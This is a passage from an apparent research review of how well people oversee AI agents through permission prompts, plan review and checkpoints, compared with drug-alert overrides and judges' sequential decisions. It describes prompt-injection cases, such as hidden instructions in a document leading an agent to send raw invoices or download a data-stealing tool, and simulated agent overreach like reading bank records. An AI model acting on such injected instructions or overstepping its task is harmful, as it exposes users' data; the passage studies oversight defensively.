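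Students in the app store experiment saw about five warnings a day, with nights and weekends to recover. A single programming job can produce dozens of prompts, which should make habituation worse. But a developer who has given an agent a task may know what to expect and care about the outcome, unlike someone paid a dollar to review games. Because of these differences, nobody can calculate a developer's catch rate from these experiments.

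Users probably have stronger reasons to click past a warning when they are working with an agent. Someone who turns back from a suspicious website can often find the same information elsewhere, but a developer who refuses a command may halt work that they asked for and still need. That developer is more like the laboratory participants who clicked through warnings to finish their task than the people who left a malware page. Frightening warnings would work poorly if most commands were safe, because users would either reject useful work or learn to ignore the warnings. Hospital drug alerts have the same problem, and doctors override most of them.

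Randomly changing every prompt's appearance should slow habituation somewhat, but a distinctive look would be more useful if it carried information. A tool could reserve one for commands that delete files or reach a shared server. The tool would then have to recognize dangerous commands, and any it missed would look routine and safe. Remembering a user's earlier approvals, as Firefox did for individual websites, also reduces repetition. This is safer when the remembered permission is narrow, but the allow-rules in coding tools are often broad.

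Attention-forcing designs seem best suited to a few severe actions. In the branch-deletion example, a tool could require the developer to type the name of the shared server before deleting anything on it. This would take a few seconds and make it hard to miss that the deletion affects the shared server. Developers would quickly find such a step intolerable if every command required it. It also would not help with the malicious `cargo build`, because nothing in the command reveals the danger.

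Plan approvals come less often than permission prompts, so repetition alone should reduce reviewers' attention more slowly. But the experiments with attractors used a dialog with one important field, which the designers had identified in advance. A plan may contain ten steps, any of which could be harmful, and making the reviewer type out one step doesn't make them read the others.

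## Experiments on people approving the actions and plans of AI agents

Unlike a browser warning, a permission prompt concerns a step in work the user has delegated. Five recent experiments come closer to that situation. In each, people checked an agent's actions or plans, and the researchers knew which ones were bad.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic published the largest of these experiments in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not which behavior the researchers were studying. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command did no damage, because only the displayed text had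 changed.

The testers rejected the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved and allowed only six that a tester had rejected.

| | Tester rejected | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | **143** | **910** | **1,053** |

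Based on the second row, using the testers as a backstop to the classifier would have helped little. If they had reviewed only what the classifier let through, with the same care, the combined catch rate would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

With so many testers, chance could have moved the human catch rate by only about two percentage points either way. The design raises more serious doubts. Anthropic sells the product that replaces human approval, so it had a commercial interest in the result. Its post gives no examples of the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious they were or whether they were the kind the classifier was built to block. The 89% is at least close to the 83% the company reported earlier on 52 real cases of overreach, though that test was also in-house.

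The testers also had little to lose, since the code was not theirs. Someone working on a disposable machine may see no reason to refuse a command that would wipe it, just as participants in laboratory studies of browser warnings clicked through them because they felt safe in the lab. Developers protecting their own files might catch more. But the testers knew somebody was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual. The post doesn't report whether anyone asked them afterward what they had approved. Their answers would have helped distinguish testers who overlooked the command from those who noticed it and didn't mind.

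The most important missing figure is the false-rejection rate, for both the testers and the classifier. Testers who rejected 13.6% of all commands at random would have had the same catch rate.

The 97% approval rate that Anthropic reports for ordinary use can serve as a rough substitute for the testers' approval rate on safe commands. If the testers likewise rejected 3% of safe commands, their d′ would be about 0.8, which is poor but better than guessing. This estimate is only illustrative, because the 3% comes from other people doing their own work, and some of the commands they rejected may have been harmful. The estimate also depends heavily on the assumed rejection rate, since d′ would be about 1.5 if the testers rejected 0.5% of safe commands and about 0.2 if they rejected 10%.

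### Did the testers get worse during a session?

The human catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. One would expect this pattern from approval fatigue, but the published account does not rule out another explanation.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized the position of that command. If the command appeared after a fixed amount of time, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts would be the fastest clickers, who may have been careless from the start. The catch rate could then fall from 17% to 5%, as reported, without anyone's attention changing. This would happen if, for example, careful testers always caught 25% of dangerous commands and careless testers always caught 5%, and the early group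 had 60% careful testers while the late group had none.

Randomizing the position of each tester's assigned prompt would remove much of this problem, provided that few testers stopped before reaching it. Even then, the decline would not show that people had become worse at recognizing danger. If false rejections fell from 3% to 0.5% over the same period, d′ would stay at about 0.9, and the testers would only have become more reluctant to reject anything. Habituation, a wish to finish and growing trust in the agent could each have contributed.

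The decline, whatever its cause, accounts for a small part of the failure, since the testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in their sessions. Turan's simulated reviewer, which stops everything at first and then tires, is therefore a poor model of these people. Shorter sessions might have kept their catch rate near 17%, which is still very low.

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but noted that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He called for independent confirmation of a separate claim about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads. In his example, a project's test instructions include first downloading files with a tool that secretly sends the user's data elsewhere. He doubted that any version of auto mode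 could prevent this. A human reviewer would also have trouble preventing it, as with the malicious `cargo build`.

### Deciding in advance with standing rules

If people judge individual requests badly, they might do better by setting rules before the agent starts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant during one day of email, travel and errands. It proposed 18 actions. Eleven were needed to do what the user had asked, such as booking a ride to the airport, and seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions.

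One group of 34 people approved or denied every action. A second group of 44 had automated review, in which a model let eight actions run and passed ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The remaining 35 set standing rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

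People who approved every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, compared with 53.9% under automated review and about 40% under standing rules. After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point gap between standing rules and automated review was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

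Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so 199 of the 245 overreach actions came back to them as permission prompts. They approved 133 of these, which made up most of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead. The other 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules. The table shows how often participants approved each action when prompted.

| Overreach action | Per-action approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
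|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| **All seven** | **40%** | **46%** | **67%** |

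The last column exaggerates the difference, because people who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts for it, and they were probably the most likely to refuse. But this explains only part of the gap. Even counting the actions the rules blocked automatically, 60% of overreach actions went ahead under standing rules, compared with 40% under per-action approval.

Yan can't explain why people became more permissive after setting rules. They may have felt protected by the rules and read the prompts less carefully. They blocked less than the other groups but reported feeling about as much in control.

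Another possible weakness is that Yan assigned the first participants to groups at random but later recruited more people only for the standing-rules group. But the gap was slightly larger, at 25 points, among the 94 eligible participants from the first round. The stakes were imaginary and the task took about 11 minutes, so the experiment is better evidence about how people use rules than about how approval works over weeks.

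Approving overreach also may not have been a mistake. Nearly everyone allowed the call to the airport, and a traveler may be glad of cheap insurance they hadn't asked for. Before the task, however, Yan had asked participants whether an assistant should do such things automatically, ask first, or never do them. In the standing-rules group, 56 prompts were for overreach of a kind the participant had said an assistant should never do, and participants approved 24 of them. Some may have changed their minds on seeing the details, but these approvals are harder to explain as a matter of preference.

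Members of the automated-review group saw ten prompts instead of 18, and seven of the ten were overreach. Theories of fatigue and of rare targets both predict that removing safe prompts should help people catch the remaining bad ones, but this group blocked slightly less than the people who saw all 18. The result doesn't refute either theory, because 18 prompts are probably too few to tire anyone and overreach was already common in the larger set. But it suggests that filtering out safe prompts won't necessarily make people stricter about the rest. The model's involvement might even have reassured the group's members.

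Unlike Anthropic's study, this one measured false rejections. The per-action group rejected 5.9% of necessary actions, which together with its catch rate gives a d′ of about 1.8. These amateurs may have done so much better than the paid testers because bad actions made up 39% of the requests, rather than one action in a long session, and because each prompt described its action in plain language, such as "read your private messages", that people could judge without technical knowledge.

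### Showing how an action fits with earlier ones

Plain wording in an approval prompt is not enough when the harm depends on something the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Malicious instructions in a document lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it later asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the filename looks harmless, so the prompt contains no sign that anything is wrong.

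The researchers had 80 volunteers judge 12 proposals each, half of them malicious, using one of four interfaces. The simplest showed a short description of the action. Another added the exact details of the command. A third also showed the user's original instructions and a chronological log of the agent's actions. The last, which they call a consent ledger, had the same facts as the log plus a statement connecting them, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." The ledger did not indicate whether the action broke the user's rules.

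| Interface | Catch rate | False rejections | d′ | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45% | 8% | 1.3 | 16 seconds |
| Exact command | 57% | 10% | 1.4 | 23 seconds |
| Instructions and log | 68% | 13% | 1.6 | 39 seconds |
| Consent ledger | 76% | 14% | 1.8 | 33 seconds |

The d′ values, calculated from the pooled rates, suggest that people with more information discriminated better and were also more willing to reject. If d′ had stayed at 1.3 and only the threshold had changed, the catch rate would have risen from 45% to about 57%, so better discrimination accounts for more than half of the improvement.

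The ledger's advantage over the log is uncertain. Hossain and colleagues estimate that it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When the violation depended on several linked steps, reviewers made 7 unsafe approvals out of 30 with either interface. A single sentence may not be enough to explain a long chain of events. The experiment also did not include a ledger with a false or incomplete statement, which reviewers might have believed. Hossain and colleagues cite work by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues in which a display helped people find an agent's errors faster but also gave them false confidence.

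Developers wouldn't tolerate so many false rejections for long in ordinary use. If one proposal in 100 were harmful, reviewers with the ledger's error rates would reject about 140 safe actions in every 1,000 proposals to catch eight harmful ones.

### Trusting and repairing whole plans

People who review a plan can in principle see how its steps fit together before the agent carries out any of them. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied whether this helps. Its 248 participants used an agent for six simulated tasks, including exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and planning a trip. The agent wrote a plan for each task and then turned each main step into an action. Three of the plans were correct and three were flawed.

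The researchers varied whether participants could edit the plan or had to accept it as written, and whether the agent then carried it out automatically or let them check and correct each action. All participants also said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

Averaged over the three tasks, participants who couldn't edit the plans distrusted the flawed ones about 13% of the time and the correct ones about as often. Their d′, a signal detection measure of how well they told the two apart, was therefore about zero. He et al. attribute the misplaced trust to how plausible the plans looked, since all of them had a clear structure and covered most of what the user had asked for.

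This comparison is somewhat unfair to the participants, because a flawed plan could still work. With no human involvement, the agent paid the credit card bill correctly 78% of the time despite the flaw in its plan. The currency plan is a clearer failure, because it never succeeded without editing. It put two transactions in one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step. A tutorial had explained this limit, yet about 84% of the people who couldn't edit the plan trusted it.

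Editing helped only a little, raising the success rate on the currency task from zero to between 10% and 13%. It also damaged plans that had been correct, and success at setting an alarm, one of the simplest tasks, fell from about 92% to 78% when people could edit the plan. Of the 121 participants who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan, but they didn't reliably change the right things. People can also refuse the wrong plans, so Anthropic's report that Claude Code users refuse 39% of plans isn't enough evidence that they recognize bad ones.

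Even perfect plan review would not have caught the agent's error in the trip task. The plan was correct but didn't reveal which itinerary the agent would choose. The agent usually chose one that conflicted with the user's request, and only 6% of fully automatic attempts succeeded. When people could check each action, they had a chance to see the error, and success rose to about 23%, though most still missed it. Across all six tasks, however, neither editing plans nor checking actions consistently improved results.

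These results come from GPT-3.5-turbo, a much weaker model than those in current agents. Better models probably make fewer crude mistakes like the one in the currency plan, but the remaining mistakes may be harder to find. The participants were online workers who earned a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result. A developer reviewing a plan for their own project would know and care more about it.

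### When to stop and check

Another approach is to let the agent work and have the user check its progress at intervals. Unlike permission prompts, these checks come after the steps they cover. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) develops a model for timing them.

Checking often takes time, but checking rarely means that a mistake can spoil more of the later work. Suppose the user checks after *n* steps and discovers that the agent first went wrong at step *m*. The user then looks through the steps to find the mistake, corrects it, and waits while the agent redoes everything from there. The added time is:

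*m* × (time to inspect a step) + time to correct + (*n* − *m* + 1) × (time to redo a step)

In the researchers' shopping task, the agent took eight steps and needed 20 seconds to redo each one. If it made a mistake on the first step and the user checked only at the end, redoing the work would take 160 seconds. With a check after the second step, it would take 40 seconds. The model weights these times by the probability of an error at each step and works backward from the end of the task to find the schedule of checks with the shortest expected time.

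In an experiment, 48 people each supervised simulated agents that were shopping, editing images or playing a cooking game. They finished in 229 seconds on average with the scheduled checkpoints, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds they took with a single check at the end. Checkpoints cut the time by about 29% when the mistake came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the mistake came late. Most participants (81%) preferred the checkpoints.

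The experiment measured time, not how often users caught errors, and the model assumes that users always notice when something has gone wrong. In a preliminary study by Zhou and colleagues, eight people checked five tasks each and missed an error in five of the 40 attempts. Missing an error at a checkpoint could do extra harm, because the model treats every step before an approved checkpoint as correct. A user who wrongly approved the first checkpoint and later noticed a problem would start searching from a point past the step that caused it.

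The agents in this experiment were also unreliable, with a 7% to 12.5% chance of an error at each step, and six of each participant's seven tasks contained a mistake. People who expect mistakes that often are likely to look for them. The model would schedule fewer checks for a more reliable agent, but its calculation includes only lost time, not other damage. For example, discovering at a checkpoint that the agent has deleted a shared branch doesn't restore the branch. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, which would have to come before the action to prevent the harm.

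### The missing test of time pressure

None of these five experiments reports varying time pressure. He and colleagues asked participants how rushed they felt, and those who could edit plans reported more time pressure, but nobody gave them a deadline. Some of Anthropic's testers may have hurried to finish, but we can't tell from the published figures. The closest evidence on deadlines therefore comes from the experiments on AI advice described earlier.

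Hossain and colleagues' four interfaces could be used to test the effect of time pressure directly. Researchers could randomly give some reviewers 15 seconds per decision and let others take as long as they liked. Reviewers who saw only a short description typically took 16 seconds, so the limit should make little difference to them. Reviewers with the full log typically took 39 seconds and would have to leave much of it unread. If their catch rate fell to that of people who saw only the short description, the extra information would be of little use to a reviewer in a hurry. The catch rate might fall less with the consent ledger, because it explains the connection between the steps in one sentence just above the buttons.

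## Hospital records of drug-safety alerts

For more than 20 years, hospitals have recorded how doctors respond to automated drug warnings. Unlike most experiments on prompts and warnings, these records concern real patients, and experts can later review a patient's chart to judge whether the doctor was right to dismiss a warning.

### From prescription to override

When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, the prescribing system checks the order against a database of known hazards and the patient's record. An alert interrupts the order if the system finds a problem, such as an allergy to the drug, an interaction with another drug the patient takes, or kidneys too weak for the usual dose. The doctor can then cancel the order, change it, or override the alert by confirming the order unchanged.

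Researchers don't all count overrides the same way. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* also counts cases in which a doctor accepted the alert but ordered the same drug for the same patient within 48 hours. Many doctors had done this, so counting only clicks would have overstated their compliance.

A 90% override rate for drug alerts doesn't indicate the same degree of carelessness as a 90% approval rate for an AI agent's requests. Dismissing an alert and approving a request both let an action go ahead, but the doctor wrote the order and usually has a reason for it, while the user is judging a proposal that the agent wrote. Automation bias makes users too quick to approve requests, but it would make doctors too quick to obey alerts. Drug alerts also appear only when software has found a specific hazard, which the alert names, whereas many permission prompts appear because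 of the type of command, whether or not anything looks wrong.

### How often doctors override alerts

When Heleen van der Sijs led the introduction of a prescribing system at a Rotterdam hospital, doctors told her they often overrode alerts without reading them. Her 2006 review with colleagues, reprinted in *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, 2009), found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Warnings of serious overdoses were an exception, and doctors at one hospital overrode 27% of them.

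Override rates have stayed high. A later review of 34 studies of interaction alerts found rates from 55% to 98%. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts. In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) watched prescribers on three heart wards in England override 69% of 199 alerts.

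Alert fatigue is the usual explanation for overridden alerts, as O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed note in a review of 44 studies. But researchers seldom define it precisely. A 2026 analysis of systematic reviews on alert fatigue found only one article with a measurable definition. The analysis recommended a stricter one, a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. An override rate alone can't show fatigue in this sense, because it doesn't measure change over time or identify which responses were appropriate.

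### Overload or desensitization

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to separate two mechanisms, desensitization and cognitive overload. Desensitization is much the same as habituation. Overloaded doctors receive too much information to tell useful alerts from useless ones. Redesigned alerts might help desensitized doctors, but overloaded doctors need fewer uninformative alerts.

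The records cover 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York between 2010 and mid-2013. The clinicians received about 326,000 drug alerts and 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening. They accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts, which left little room for acceptance to fall further, so the clearest results are for the reminders. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders.

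| Characteristic (median) | Reminders accepted by clinicians above the median | Reminders accepted by clinicians below the median |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders per visit (3.2) | 15.8% | 26.7% |
| Share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient in the same year (26.2%) | 17.0% | 25.4% |
| Patient visits per year (1,357) | 21.8% | 20.6% |

After adjustment for other differences, acceptance was 30% lower in relative terms for each additional reminder per visit, for example 14% instead of 20%. It was 10% lower, also in relative terms, for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats. The number of visits per year made no clear difference.

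The 30% drop may not be causal, because Ancker and colleagues compared different clinicians, whose patients and habits also differed. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit even accepted more reminders, though the researchers suspect that this reflects sicker patients who take more drugs. If the drop were causal, adding reminders could reduce the total number that clinicians accept. For example, a clinician who sees three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them accepts 0.60 per visit, while one who sees four and accepts 14% accepts 0.56. That would resemble the optimum in Turan's simulation, where showing a reviewer more requests eventually does harm.

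The workload finding is weak evidence about time pressure, because a clinician with many visits a year may work more days, and the records didn't show how rushed anyone was. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* linked fatigue to both time pressure and poorly timed alerts. One interviewee dismissed prompts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart because they had opened it for another purpose. Most of the reminders in Ancker and colleagues' study also appeared when a clinician opened a chart.

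To test for desensitization, Ancker and colleagues tracked how often clinicians accepted six newly introduced reminders. If clinicians were becoming desensitized, acceptance should have started high and then declined. Only a flu vaccination reminder showed this pattern, probably because patients who came late in the season had already had the vaccine elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose slowly and then fell, and the remaining three showed no clear trend.

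This is weak evidence against desensitization. The reminders were new, but the organization had used the system since 2003, and the typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year. If habituation spreads between similar messages, as the research on security warnings suggests, clinicians may have paid little attention to the new reminders from the start. Ancker and colleagues also cite a randomized study of a new alert that asked doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial, in which the response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

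Clinicians who had overridden a reminder the first time overrode 87.9% of its repeats for the same patient, compared with 51.9% if they had accepted it the first time. Those who kept overriding may have stopped reading the reminders, or they may have already considered the question for that patient. In *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care*, the odds of accepting an interaction alert were 97% lower if the patient had taken the drug before. Doctors can reasonably dismiss an alert about a drug the patient has already tolerated.

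### When overriding is the right decision

Doctors in Boston overrode allergy alerts and kidney-related alerts at almost the same rate, but reviewers judged the allergy overrides appropriate far more often. *Overrides of Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Primary Care Clinics*, by Slight, Nanji and colleagues, covers 157,483 alerts from 2009 to 2011. Doctors overrode 77.4% of the allergy alerts and 78.0% of the alerts that recommended a different drug because of poor kidney function. Members of the team checked patients' charts for a sample of 600 overrides of all types and judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney overrides. The table applies these rates to 1,000 alerts of each type.

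| Outcome | Allergy alerts | Kidney alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Overridden, appropriately | 712 | 94 |
| Overridden, inappropriately | 62 | 686 |
| Accepted | 226 | 220 |

Even if every accepted alert was correct, doctors heeded at most 24% of the kidney alerts and at most 78% of the allergy alerts that they should have heeded. The override rates alone would not show this difference.

Allergy alerts are often wrong. In the Boston clinics, clinicians' most common explanation for overriding one was that the patient had taken the drug before without a reaction. A recorded allergy to a pill that combines two drugs may also trigger an alert for either drug alone. Slight, Beeler and Seger (2016) examined more than 150,000 allergy warnings and found that clinicians overrode 81% of those for hospital patients and 77% of those for outpatients. Independent reviewers judged more than 96% of the overrides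 appropriate.

Overriding alerts can also be harmful. In a study of six Boston intensive care units during a different period, two pharmacists judged 2,448 overrides and considered 81.6% appropriate. The odds of a possible or definite drug injury were about six times as high after an inappropriate override as after an appropriate one. However, 52 of the 56 injuries could also have had other causes, such as the patient's illness.

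The intensive care records are also evidence that doctors still noticed some alerts and did not dismiss them all by reflex. Staff overrode 97.1% of kidney alerts but only 2.3% of alerts about drugs that older patients should not take. The researchers suggest that the second type was better matched to the individual patient.

Screening alerts for importance raises acceptance but doesn't eliminate bad overrides. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined interaction alerts at clinics that had already removed many unimportant ones, and doctors accepted 40% of the rest. Reviewers examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode most often. They judged 68.2% appropriate, but the others exposed patients to risks including heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure.

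An appropriate override doesn't prove that the doctor considered the alert. A doctor who dismissed every allergy alert in the Boston clinics without reading it would have been right at least 71% of the time. In a survey that van der Sijs and her coauthors reviewed, 22% of general practitioners admitted to overriding drug-interaction alerts without checking them. Reviews that cover only overridden alerts can't show whether doctors accept correct alerts more often than incorrect ones.

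Poor alerts can harm patients even if doctors are right to dismiss nearly all of them. Fierce Healthcare, a trade publication, recounts the case of a two-year-old boy whose record listed an allergy to one group of antibiotics. Staff overrode more than 100 allergy alerts to give him other medicines. When a new allergy was added to his record, they continued to give him an unsuitable drug, and he later died. The published case study attributed the oversight to desensitization, and his decline partly to the confusion. A single case can't show how common such failures are, but a run of justified overrides could plausibly make a mistake more likely.

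### Removing and ranking alerts

When most alerts are poor, removing them is the obvious remedy, but this can lower the override rate without making anyone pay more attention. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after it retired irrelevant interaction alerts. Suppose pharmacists override 93 of 100 alerts and the hospital removes 50 that they would always have overridden. They will then override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%. An increase in the number of important alerts they heed would be better evidence that they were paying more attention.

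Reducing interruptions may still be worthwhile, but staff have to agree on which alerts to remove. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008), in *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, asked 18 doctors and six pharmacists about 24 alerts that doctors at their hospital often overrode. Turning alerts off for the whole hospital proved problematic because departments monitored patients differently and doctors differed in their knowledge of drugs. For example, a surgeon may have no other warning of a risk that a heart specialist already knows about.

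Tiering keeps the alerts but makes the serious ones more forceful. The hospital in the 2026 study *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* used three levels.

| Level | Alerts | Prescriptions intercepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |

The hospital assigned the levels by type of problem, so the table can't show how much of the difference came from the level itself. Prescribers might have changed more of the dangerous prescriptions whatever the alert looked like. The table does show that the lowest level achieved little, since the system issued about 100 reminders for each prescription it intercepted.

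Labeling alerts by severity does not guarantee that doctors will comply more often. In one study that van der Sijs reviewed, doctors overrode 89% of the most serious interaction alerts and 85% of the least serious. When she later added severity levels to the alert texts at her own hospital, doctors were better informed but overrode more alerts. That could be an improvement if they dismissed mainly minor alerts, but a total count of overrides doesn't separate minor alerts from serious ones.

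### Blocking the order

A hard stop blocks an order, so nobody can override it with a reflexive click. Brian Strom and colleagues tested a slightly weaker version at two Philadelphia hospitals in 2006 and 2007. Their alert covered warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and a common antibiotic that makes patients on warfarin much more likely to bleed. According to Strom and Schinnar (2011) in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, clinicians saw a message that prescribing the two together was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. They could bypass the block by phoning a pharmacist or by stating on the screen that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular type of pneumonia.

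The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to this near-hard stop or to the hospitals' usual practice, in which a pharmacist phoned to warn them. They counted a response as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. The success rate was 57.2% for the 194 alerts in the near-hard stop group and 13.5% for the 148 cases in the other group that would have triggered an alert. The success rate was highest in the first three months and then declined steadily, but the groups still differed at the end.

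The block also delayed treatment that patients needed. One patient waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not receive it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin for one and three days. These four were among only 52 patients whose orders triggered the block. Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals, said none of the four was harmed, but the ethics board considered the delays serious enough to end the trial early. The board had initially questioned whether denying the control group the alert was ethical, because the alert seemed certain to work.

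The trial's measure of success favored the block because it counted every abandoned order as a good result, including orders for drugs that the patient needed. The trial therefore shows that clinicians abandoned more orders, but not that they got better at telling dangerous orders from necessary ones. It also didn't establish whether the block prevented enough bleeding to outweigh the delays. The hospitals returned to phone calls from pharmacists, and Penn Medicine reported that about 300 patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason.

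A similar block for AI agents would require the developer to type a shared server's name before the agent could delete anything on it. Such blocks may be better suited to agents than to hospitals, because delaying a software change by a few hours usually matters less than leaving a patient without warfarin for a few days. But a block could also interrupt an agent that is restoring a failed service or fixing a security hole.

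## Decision records of judges, loan officers and inspectors

Courts, banks and sports leagues keep records of decisions in the order people made them. If cases arrive in random order, one decision should not help predict the next. If it does, that suggests something other than the merits influenced the decisions.

### How one answer can affect the next

The gambler's fallacy is the belief that a run of one outcome makes the opposite outcome more likely. Someone who has seen a fair coin land heads three times may feel that tails is due, although its chance is still one half. Similarly, a judge who has approved three applicants in a row may expect the fourth to be weak.

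People may also become stricter because they compare each case with the last one, so a sound application looks poor after an outstanding one. Others set themselves an informal quota and become harder to persuade as they use it up. Carry-over has the opposite effect, because the person repeats the last answer. Tiredness can make people stricter or more lenient, because it tends to favor whichever answer takes less effort, and that depends on the job.

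| Influence | Effect after a run of approvals | What would help identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast with earlier cases | Rejection more likely if those cases were unusually good | The quality of the last case matters, not only the answer to it |
| Carry-over of the last answer | Approval more likely | The link is strongest between neighboring decisions |
| Gambler's fallacy | Rejection more likely | The effect is largest when the current case is unclear |
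| Self-imposed quota | Rejection more likely | The total number of approvals matters more than the last answer |
| Tiredness | The easier answer more likely | The effect grows with work done and shrinks after a break |

### Asylum judges, umpires and loan officers

In *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) studied decisions by American asylum judges, Indian loan officers and baseball umpires. All three groups were somewhat less likely to say yes if they had just said yes, at least under some conditions. Their pre-publication slides (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2015) give the detailed results.

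The asylum records cover 150,357 decisions by 357 judges between 1985 and 2013. Courts assign cases to judges at random, and judges hear them in the order of filing. On average they grant asylum in 30% of cases.

| Decisions included | Change in the chance of asylum if the judge granted the previous case |
|---|---|
| All | −0.5 percentage points |
| Excluding judges with extreme grant rates | −1.1 |
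| Also limited to cases on the same day | −1.6 |
| Also limited to cases of the same legal type | −3.3 |

The half-point difference in the full sample could be due to chance, but the larger differences in the narrower samples are harder to explain that way. The effect was stronger after streaks, and in the narrowest sample an applicant's chance of a grant was 5.5 percentage points lower after two grants than after two denials. The effect was also larger, at about 6 points, when consecutive applicants had the same nationality. It was smaller among experienced judges (1.6 points) than among less experienced ones (4.8 points).

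Baseball records, unlike asylum records, show which decisions were right, because cameras measure where each pitch went. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire must call a strike if the pitch crossed a defined zone and a ball if it didn't. For pitches at the same location, umpires were 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a strike if they had called the previous pitch a strike. The previous call mattered mainly when the current pitch was hard to judge. The difference was 3.5 points for pitches within an inch and a half of the zone's edge, but only 0.2 points for obvious ones.

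Chicago Booth's *What's Next, Heads or Tails?* describes an experiment with 188 loan officers who had worked in banking for an average of ten years. In each session they judged six real past loan applications in random order. One group earned the same amount for every loan they approved, good or bad, and were 8 percentage points less likely to approve a loan if they had approved the previous one. Officers who earned more for accurate decisions showed almost no effect.

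Among officers who approved a moderate share of loans, the effect was about 23 points with flat pay and 5 points with pay for accuracy. It was about 6 points smaller for each doubling of the time an officer spent on the current file. Officers chose how long to read, so this doesn't prove that extra time reduces the bias. But the pattern fits the drift-diffusion model, in which an expectation formed before reading has more influence on a hurried decision.

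Some alternation would have been sensible for officers who knew how the loan experiment was designed. Every set of six contained four good loans and two bad ones, so the next loan was good 60% of the time after a good loan and 80% of the time after a bad one. But nobody told the officers this, and any who had worked it out should have alternated most when they were paid for accuracy. Officers actually alternated least under those conditions.

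Chen and colleagues also tested the other explanations. The previous decision still mattered after they adjusted for the share of recent approvals, which should have accounted for the pattern if officials were filling a quota. If officials were contrasting each case with the one before, an especially strong case should have hurt the next applicant more than an ordinary approval did, but the researchers found no sign of this among judges or loan officers. Among baseball umpires, the effect was larger after obvious calls (1.8 points) than after ambiguous ones (1.2 points), whereas umpires compensating teams for doubtful calls should have produced the reverse.

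The research is weakest in its evidence against contrast, the tendency to judge a case by comparison with the previous one. The researchers predicted the strength of each asylum case from facts about the applicant, which probably leave out much of what a judge hears. They acknowledge in the 2016 paper that contrast may still explain some of the results.

### A harmful request after 50 approvals

In these studies, a run of approvals made the next approval less likely. If the same held for people reviewing an agent's requests, they would scrutinize requests more closely after a long run of safe ones. The size of this effect would depend on how often they expect harm.

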